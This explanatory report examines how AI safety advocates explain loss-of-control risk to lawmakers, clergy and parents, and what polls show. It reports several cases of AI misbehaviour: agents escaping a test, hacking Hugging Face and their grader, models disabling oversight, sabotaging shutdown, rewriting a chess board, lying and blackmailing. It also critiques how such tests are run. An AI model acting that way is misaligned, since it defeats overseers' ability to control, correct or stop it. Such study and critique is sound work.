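# How AI safety advocates communicate with lawmakers, faith leaders and parents

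## Who is trying to persuade whom about AI risk

AI safety advocacy is organised work to win rules, or public support for rules, that reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew quickly in the United States and Britain after 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Most advocates belong to small nonprofit groups. They speak to lawmakers and to the voters lawmakers listen to, especially parents and clergy. AI companies and their investors lobby the same lawmakers, often for lighter rules. The two sides are hard to distinguish because the heads of some of the largest AI companies have also asked for more oversight since September 2026.

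Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These systems increasingly work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies are trying to. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend.

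### Four kinds of harm

Advocates are concerned about at least four kinds of harm, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Some harms already affect users. Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), complained to US Senate leaders in September that AI companies had repeatedly released products that endanger their users. These harms have victims who can testify, and lawmakers know the remedies from other consumer products.

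Misuse occurs when an AI system does something terrible because its user wants it to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it can begin even when the user asked for nothing harmful. Either could lead to a catastrophe, meaning mass death or societal collapse, with extinction as the extreme case.

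The argument for extinction risk concerns systems that do not exist yet. Companies already use AI to help design the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this accelerates, systems may improve faster than people can test them. A system more capable than its overseers, with aims they did not intend, might then evade correction, gather money and computing power, and become impossible for people to stop. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' course to Russian roulette. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs officials on these dangers, concedes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and many economists disagree with this reasoning.

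Speakers often list several AI harms together. When Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December, he listed extinction first, then jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democratic institutions, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). A long list gives more listeners something to agree with, but people who agree about one harm may not agree about the others. The head of CeSIA writes that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the last G7 meeting before July 2026, and that the ministers' declaration did not include loss of control.

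### The groups

ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence. It started in Britain and has briefed members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025 under its American director, Connor Leahy. ControlAI does not name any donors in its description of that work. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It campaigns for an international halt to training more powerful systems, both in the street and by letter.

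The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In March 2023, it organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Encode began in 2020 as a student group and has since begun working on legislation. It co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

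ARI, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington for federal rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, works mainly through the media and tries to reach conservatives as well as liberals. Public First, which Carson set up with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, spends money to help elect candidates who favour AI rules. Anthropic, which would have to follow such rules, gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

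All this is small compared with other causes. The head of CeSIA counts roughly 45 non-technical organisations and about 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide, of whom perhaps a fifth meet officials or journalists while the rest do research. The United Nations climate process had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025. These figures come from someone who is arguing for more advocacy funding and who says some of the essay's claims may not survive scrutiny, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

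### What changed in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, advocates had little to show people who asked for an example of loss of control. The head of CeSIA, writing by early July, listed "nothing legible has happened yet" among the obstacles, but a legible incident occurred within days.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation on 26 August. Amodei, who links to it in his essay, calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and says they tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

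Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one well-placed man's forecast. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a more mundane explanation, negligence across the industry. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly sealed test lets agents out but does little to explain why they then attacked a third party.

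In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* put the thread's audience in the tens of millions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed the thread in a personal capacity.

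These statements are strong evidence of what some laboratory staff believe and weaker evidence of what will happen. Both Coxon and Hubinger added that current models pose no threat of extinction, but this qualification spread less widely than the headline.

Amodei's essay appeared days later. He argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had not made sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

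By 14 September, President Trump had pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). He called some of the alarm a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy" (EURweb, *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*). He also argued that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that further restrictions could cause the country to lose its lead over China (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*). Later that month, he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives on internal and external safety audits. By early December, the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

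Amodei's standing as an advocate of the slowdown also changed that autumn. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that the shares rose 15.9% that day. Cynics had already read his September essay as marketing ahead of the share sale. From the safety side, Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws rivals into a race to superintelligence while holding itself to a standard that is still "woefully inadequate".

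### From disclosure to prohibition

Campaigners call the specific action they request an "ask". AI safety groups' asks differ so much that two advocates who both fear human extinction may oppose each other's bills.

The mildest rules, such as SB 53, require disclosure. A developer must publish its safety plan, assess the risks of its models and report incidents, but it remains largely free to choose its own safety practices. The signatories of the September 2026 letter, including ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute, ask for more. They want government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, and they do not want Congress to override stronger state laws in exchange. They call this a minimum. ControlAI and PauseAI did not sign the letter.

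*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model.
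- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues regard that delay as its biggest problem.

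*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes limits on pace among its principles for legislation, along with risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. But Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A new group called Irreplaceable wants such a pause, and in the first week of December it began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good law.

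A ban on superintelligence is in one respect narrower than a freeze, because it leaves existing models alone and forbids only a future kind of system. Its drafters therefore have to define that system before anyone has seen one. ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on data centres because, it says, they do not address extinction, and it answers the China objection by insisting that the ban cover every country and every non-state group. Sanders combines the two approaches in a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced work until safety rules exist, and Representative Greg Casar is pressing the same case, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

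### Lawmakers, clergy and parents

Of the three audiences, only lawmakers can impose legal requirements on a company, and they can also call its chief executive to a hearing. They have very little time for any one subject, and they must relate it to their committee, their party and the next election. The CeSIA head grades them on four levels: aware that serious people see a problem, convinced of it, actively working on it, and willing to push on it even if that requires some sacrifice. By that count, 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, and roughly three had reached the top level. Many lawmakers become interested in AI because of other concerns. AP's summary of the White House's March 2026 legislative framework lists children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not loss of control.

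Clergy speak to the same people every week and have their confidence on questions of conscience. Campaigners call such a person a trusted messenger, meaning someone an audience already believes for reasons unrelated to the campaign. A minister or rabbi is likely to care first about human dignity, work and the care of the weak. They also have a congregation to look after and no policy staff, so a request to give a sermon or sign a statement suits them better than a request to comment on licensing thresholds.

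Parents can vote, and those whose children have come to harm can testify with an authority that no lobbyist has. They can also decide which products their children may use. Their concern starts with their own children and the chatbots already on their phones, and they may have only an evening to spend on the issue. Some organisations that parents know have moved from these concerns to the larger risks of AI. Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for families, and the Institute for Family Studies both signed the September letter, even though its minimum demands did not include additional rules on children's chatbots.

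Advocates reach lawmakers directly through briefings, drafting and testimony (inside work), or put pressure on them through voters, the press, petitions, advertising and protest (outside work). Most appeals to parents and clergy are outside work. Inside-outside campaigning combines the two so that each strengthens the other. ControlAI does both, and claims more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and more than 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. Both figures are the group's own and count contacts, not how many people changed their minds. The CeSIA head treats private belief and public pressure as mostly independent of each other. A senator may accept the argument but see no votes in acting on it, while a colleague who doubts it may support a bill because constituents keep calling.

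## Explaining the technical case to people without technical training

Explaining loss of control starts with finding out what the listener thinks an AI system is. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. A third believed that chatbots learn to write from rules that programmers wrote. When asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better.

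People who picture AI as a machine that only follows rules or looks things up will dismiss a story about a system evading its overseers as bad programming or science fiction, because such a machine could hardly escape anyone's control.

### From what people believe to what they can do

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes how she explains the technical case to lawmakers. She borrows a rule from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that when an explanation fails, the speaker has usually gone back only one step towards what the audience already accepts, and needed to go back two or more. In the case of loss of control, people have little reason to believe that human control could get in the way of an AI agent's goal if they hear only that claim. The missing steps are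 roughly that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, and that companies are turning these systems into agents that act with little supervision.

García warns against words such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking". Describing the thing usually works better than defining the word, so a speaker can talk about tricking a chatbot into breaking its own safety rules instead of "jailbreaking". A concrete case gives the listener something to remember. Lawmakers who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words, and García finds that a dense argument may persuade them during a meeting but that they may soon forget it.

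The request comes at the end, but advocates should signal it in advance. In a later essay, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

The number of steps an advocate must explain depends on the listener. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where one member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data and another about AI-generated pornography using real people's likenesses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might block American forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusions about morality. An advocate could start from McGuire's existing worry about control,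 but would have to explain more steps to his colleagues.

### "Grown, not built"

García's best-known phrase is that AI is "grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium* by Connor Leahy and colleagues. She uses it to counter the belief that an engineer must have programmed everything an AI system does. She writes that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

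The phrase "grown, not made" accurately conveys how little direct control developers have. They do know how they train a language model, as Trott explains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* They first train it to predict the next word in a text. This training adjusts a vast set of numbers, which Trott compares to knobs, until the predictions improve. They then train the model to follow instructions. But they often cannot explain why a system that learned to predict text can do other things as well, or which numbers produce which behaviour.

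The word "grown" conveys none of this detail. Trott has used the metaphor himself, but now prefers to say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. This takes a few seconds longer to say, but a sceptical listener learns exactly what is unknown.

The metaphor can also leave the impression that AI is alive, or that nobody is responsible for it. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the release date, which a legislator thinking about liability needs to know. Comparisons with the brain have a similar drawback, because a listener who has just heard about brains will naturally expect wishes and feelings too. García explains neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, as inspired by the human brain, and this is common practice. *Why we talk about computers having brains*, an article in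 The Conversation, reports a review of nearly 50 papers in Australian law journals. Two-thirds of the explanations of neural networks referred to minds or biological neurons, while only three papers seriously engaged with the mathematics.

### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placing that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at its release, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

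García starts by handing parliamentarians the list of names, because if she opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, they ask "How so?" and she has to prove it on her own authority. They read down the list and sometimes remark on a familiar name, such as Bill Gates. She then says that she too wondered what was driving the concern, and the conversation turns to how companies train AI.

The signatures show that people who know the technology well, including those selling it, take the risk of extinction seriously. The sentence they signed doesn't cover how likely extinction is, how it would happen or what governments should do, so someone could sign it while thinking the chance was 1%. ControlAI's British campaign text begins with the first half of the sentence and ends with a call for binding regulation, and a hurried reader could conclude that the signatories had endorsed both. García's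 statement that "Nobel Prize winners" said this in 2023 is also slightly inaccurate for Hinton, who won his prize the following year.

A list of signatories leaves out everyone who disagrees. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he approached. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who find the subject interesting. Still, it gives a lawmaker a better idea of expert opinion than a list of signatories does.

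Many listeners suspect that the chief executives are hyping their product. The headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy on the day the statement came out. García replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, that Bengio has also warned about them, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly. This is a good answer to the charge that everyone is selling something, although it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

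*Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which the volunteer Alon Torres compiled from ControlAI and PauseAI material for meetings with legislators, offers a weaker reply. It argues that executives who wanted investment would play the risks down. But a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful the product is.

Advocates can also cite names instead of giving an answer. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters who meet a sceptic to acknowledge the point and then "bridge" to a core message. Its sample reply to someone who doubts that the risk is real is that the chief executives are worried, so the sceptic learns who believes in the danger but not why they believe in it.

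### Bridges, medicines and aircraft

Builders must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load. Drug companies must put a new medicine through several phases of trials, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García asks why AI should be different. She sets the argument out formally, and for aircraft it runs like this:

- Premise 1: Advanced AI is comparable to aviation and other high-risk industries.
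- Premise 2: Governments hold those industries to strict safety standards.
- Conclusion: Governments should hold advanced AI to strict safety standards too.

The other two premises only describe what governments do, so the argument needs a third to reach a conclusion about what they should do. It assumes that the existing standards are justified and that similar dangers call for similar rules. Someone who thinks drug regulators keep good medicines from patients would disagree that the existing standards are justified.

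Most critics would deny the first premise. Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If so, there is no single AI industry to compare with aviation. Advocates can answer by limiting the premise to the most capable general-purpose models, and ControlAI says it wants to regulate only "a sliver of AI". But its guide supports the comparison with bridges by mentioning AI in healthcare, transport and energy grids, where many systems are specialised and such rules would not cover them.

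Another critic would say that engineers know how aircraft fail because they have crash records and can load a wing until it breaks. Nobody has crash records for superintelligence or a test that would certify it. A sceptic takes this as a lack of evidence of danger, while García would say that a developer who cannot demonstrate safety should not go ahead. The analogy can't settle this disagreement, which is about who has the burden of proof when evidence is missing.

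Medicine is the closest of the three comparisons in that long experience and careful trials can partly make up for a missing explanation. Trott lists anaesthesia among the things people still don't fully understand, yet doctors use it every day because they have that evidence. The same could be true of AI if the trials are safe to run, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

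All three comparisons support safety checks before release. They support a ban on superintelligence only if no developer could pass those checks. ControlAI believes this is the case, but a legislator may not. García also mentions that the conversation can drift into bridges or medicines and use up the meeting.

### Guesses that turn into statistics

Torres's crib sheet has a punchier aircraft argument: "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly." This one is about odds, so it depends on where the 10% comes from. The figure for AI is somebody's judgement, whereas an airline's crash rate is calculated by dividing crashes by flights.

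ControlAI quotes Amodei as saying that his estimate of the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation "might be somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent". Torres lists this estimate under "key stats to drop". *AI Safety Briefing*, Torres's handout for lawmakers, first attributes it to Amodei alone, but by the last page attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". Torres also claims that experts disagree only about how large the risk is, and that "even the floor is 10%".

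That claim is wrong. Field cites estimates ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). He also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which a minority, roughly 40%, put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

Amodei's remark that people "maybe" understand 3% of how AI systems work has also changed as people repeated it. García quotes it with the "maybe", but on the crib sheet it becomes "Creators understand ~3%". Understanding has no unit of measurement, so the figure can only be an impression.

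An advocate can make the argument without implying that anyone has measured the risk precisely. Amodei guesses that the chance of catastrophe is 10 to 25%, LeCun thinks it is close to zero, and neither has a record of past cases to calculate from. A lawmaker may well decide that such disagreement among well-informed people justifies precautions. The aeroplane comparison also leaves out the downsides of those precautions. A passenger who stays on the ground loses a trip, whereas a country that stops developing AI may give up medical advances, and other countries may carry on.

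### Test results without their conditions

Every explanation leaves out some details, which does no harm if they wouldn't change the listener's conclusion. However, explanations of laboratory tests of AI often leave out details that would change it.

García recommends an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. She often mentions a *Times* article about it, whose headline reported that ChatGPT had tried to avoid being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how one such test worked. Researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism, which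 it sometimes did.

Unless listeners know about the instruction the model was given, they will think it rebelled unprompted. If they do know, they may wonder whether it was taking its orders too literally. Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies can't be used to distinguish these two problems. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the menacing plot in the original story made no difference to the result.

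Summerfield and colleagues give other examples of missing context. A researcher suggested using the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing in a famous 2023 case where GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the site and lied to him about being blind. In a study where a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Torres's handout reports that an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Summerfield and colleagues describe a Palisade experiment of this kind, in which the order to shut down came while the models were working through a series of maths problems. Torres leaves out the maths problems, so his readers cannot consider whether the model was trying to finish its work.

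Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. They accept some striking results, such as OpenAI's o3 model trying to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Their paper predates the attack on Hugging Face, whose victim was a real company rather than a fictional one. That attack makes it harder to attribute all such behavior to contrived scenarios, though one incident is little evidence of how often agents will behave this way.

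Even in a short meeting, an advocate can describe the Apollo test accurately: "Researchers told a model to reach its goal at all costs, and in some runs it switched off its own monitoring."

### Other common objections

Some lawmakers trust company boards to stop anything dangerous. García asks them whether boards always prevent harm. Most people admit that they don't, and the conversation can move on. Torres adds that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and lost within days. That is a simplification, because when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its public complaint was that he had not been candid. He soon returned. The episode shows that a board can fail to impose its will on a chief executive, but it is weak evidence about what a board would do if it saw a clear danger.

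Others judge AI by the chatbot they have tried. One parliamentary staffer told García that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Many people have never tried one. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot. García jokes that a robot doing a backflip persuades people better than any polished pitch, but a backflip has little to do with losing control of AI.

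The length of the tasks that AI can complete is more relevant. Torres's handout uses METR's measurements, which are based on how long a task takes a person and rose from about four minutes in 2023 to twelve hours in 2026. A speaker who uses these figures should add that the models succeed at tasks of that length only half the time.

The belief that a harmful machine must be conscious or evil is harder to shift, partly because advocates' own vocabulary encourages it. García explains that a system can work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its long-term goals, but to many people, having long-term goals sounds like having a mind. The chess example avoids this problem because people can understand that a program edited the board to win, in a way its makers didn't want, without supposing that it hates its opponent.

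From there a speaker can explain instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can require the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey knew this idea well or fairly well. Those who knew less about AI safety tended to see future AI as a controllable tool, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. The link could also arise because worried people read more about safety. When Field gave participants short readings on AI risk, their views hardly changed, so explaining the concept may persuade fewer people than advocates hope.

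### One claim for four listeners

García advises against changing the message to please an audience, because people compare notes. The wording can still change. Take the claim that AI agents may learn to get round human control, and that nobody can yet rule this out for more capable systems. A specialist might hear:

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding certain behavior. If the reward is poorly specified, the system can learn to get around human oversight. Current tests can bring out this behavior by giving systems conflicting goals, but they don't establish how often it would happen in real use. We have no validated way to rule it out in systems more capable than their evaluators.

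This is the most careful version about evidence, but it omits the consequences. It doesn't mention what such an agent might do or who would suffer, and it contains no request. A legislator needs both the stakes and a decision to make:

> Companies train AI agents by rewarding results. In staged tests, some agents have switched off their own monitoring to get the result. If a much more powerful system did that, its developer might not be able to stop it. Please support a bill that makes developers prove to an independent auditor that they can stop their systems.

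The legislator doesn't learn how often this happened, or that many experts think such fears are overstated. This version also leaves out a problem with the bill. If no validated test exists, the auditor must either reject every advanced system or approve some on incomplete evidence.

For a pastor, the question of responsibility may matter more than the mechanism:

> Companies are building machines that act on their own, and some of the builders say they may not be able to control the ones that come next. We are answerable for what we make. Would you talk with your congregation about whether anyone should build a machine that nobody can stop?

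This version leaves out the whole explanation of how training could lead to this, so the pastor has to take the builders' word for it. The closing question also makes one answer sound obvious. To discuss it fairly, a congregation would need to know that experts disagree about whether such a machine is likely, and that AI might also cure diseases.

A parent could start from something familiar:

An advocate speaking to parents might start with a child who cares only about the mark and so may learn to cheat instead of learning the subject. AI systems can pick up the same habit, because companies train them on results. This is a nuisance in a homework app, but a far more powerful system could get round the people meant to switch it off. The advocate could then ask parents to urge their representative to require independent safety tests.

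The comparison with a child is easy to remember, but it implies that the machine has a motive, which encourages the misconception that it is malicious. It also jumps from a homework app to a system that evades shutdown without mentioning the abilities and computer access such a system would need. A parent could believe that the chatbot on their child's phone is about to escape, so the speaker should say plainly that it is not.

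## What surveys and experiments show about which messages work

An advocate who rewrites a message for a pastor or a parent is usually guessing what will move that person. Polls and experiments can replace some of the guesswork if the advocate distinguishes between whether people agree with a message, how important they consider the issue compared with others (its salience), and whether they will act on it. Most people already agree that governments should regulate AI, but far fewer rank AI among their top worries, and it is even less clear what would get them to act.

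### What people tell pollsters

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults from a probability-based panel, whose members are picked at random instead of volunteering. In February and March 2026, 65% of them said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a view shared by majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

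A Gallup poll in October 2025 found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. Because the question mentioned a drawback, the result is stronger evidence of support than a poll that only asks whether people approve of regulation. But the question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cares only about stolen passwords could have said yes.

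Gallup also found that the share of Generation Z Americans who feel excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who feel angry about it rose from 22% to 31%, according to Newswav's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows*. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, concludes that the British public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. The American polls all predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so they don't measure its effect on public opinion.

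Results like these depend on the question. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents use a seven-point scale to answer "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" They can agree without thinking about which rules they want or who would write them. Another question in the survey offers a single scale from opportunity to risk. Someone who expects both new medicines and a disaster will probably choose the middle, alongside someone who has no opinion.

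Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares several groups' responses to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

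Organisations that pay for polls choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen lists one result after another in favour of regulation. In one, 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". If the pollster gave voters that reason and none on the other side, the question was partly an argument for regulation.

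A May 2025 poll for Common Sense Media shows how much the subject of a question can affect the result. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, while 81% said Congress should not stop states from enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. The second question covers more than AI, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap, but a campaigner who wanted a big number would quote the 81%. The Annenberg survey, which no campaign group ran, suggests that majority support for regulation is real, though the exact percentages in advocates' polls are less trustworthy.

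Support for AI rules is linked to people's views of government and existing rules, as well as to fear of AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it, as were people who trusted the government. In Germany, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that support for legal requirements was strongly linked to whether people thought existing rules were adequate. These findings are correlations, but they suggest a risk for campaigners who tell voters that AI companies have bought the government, since voters who believe it may see little point in asking that government for new rules.

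### Why agreement doesn't become pressure

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). This matters because lawmakers have more freedom to follow lobbyists and party leaders when voters aren't paying attention.

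The share of people who worry about an issue is a poor guide to how well it mobilises them. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls. In Seismic's own survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. If the share of people worried determined which campaigns work, campaigns about loss of control would do as well as those about jobs or relationships.

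People can also believe something alarming about AI without worrying much about it. Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI risk, cites an earlier survey in which 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks. At least 39% must therefore have held both views.

Online searches follow the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. Searching for a subject takes more initiative than answering a pollster, though it is not the same as supporting a law.

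King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use as popularity starts* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, mainly for privacy and security reasons. Lawmakers won't notice when someone stops using a chatbot, so advocates would still have to persuade these people to write to their representatives or vote on the issue.

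### Ranking messages against each other

Seismic also tested messages directly with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using a method called maximum difference scaling. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a respondent typically saw each message about three times. Forcing people to choose prevents them from giving every message a high score, as they often do on rating scales.

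Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in between and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the abstract's description of existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

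The larger limitation is that every respondent saw messages and chose between them, so the scores only rank the messages against each other. Without a comparison group that saw no messages, the scores can't show whether or how much any message raised support for a petition or a law. Respondents also had to predict what would make them act, which people often do badly.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," sharply lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might have done better or worse.

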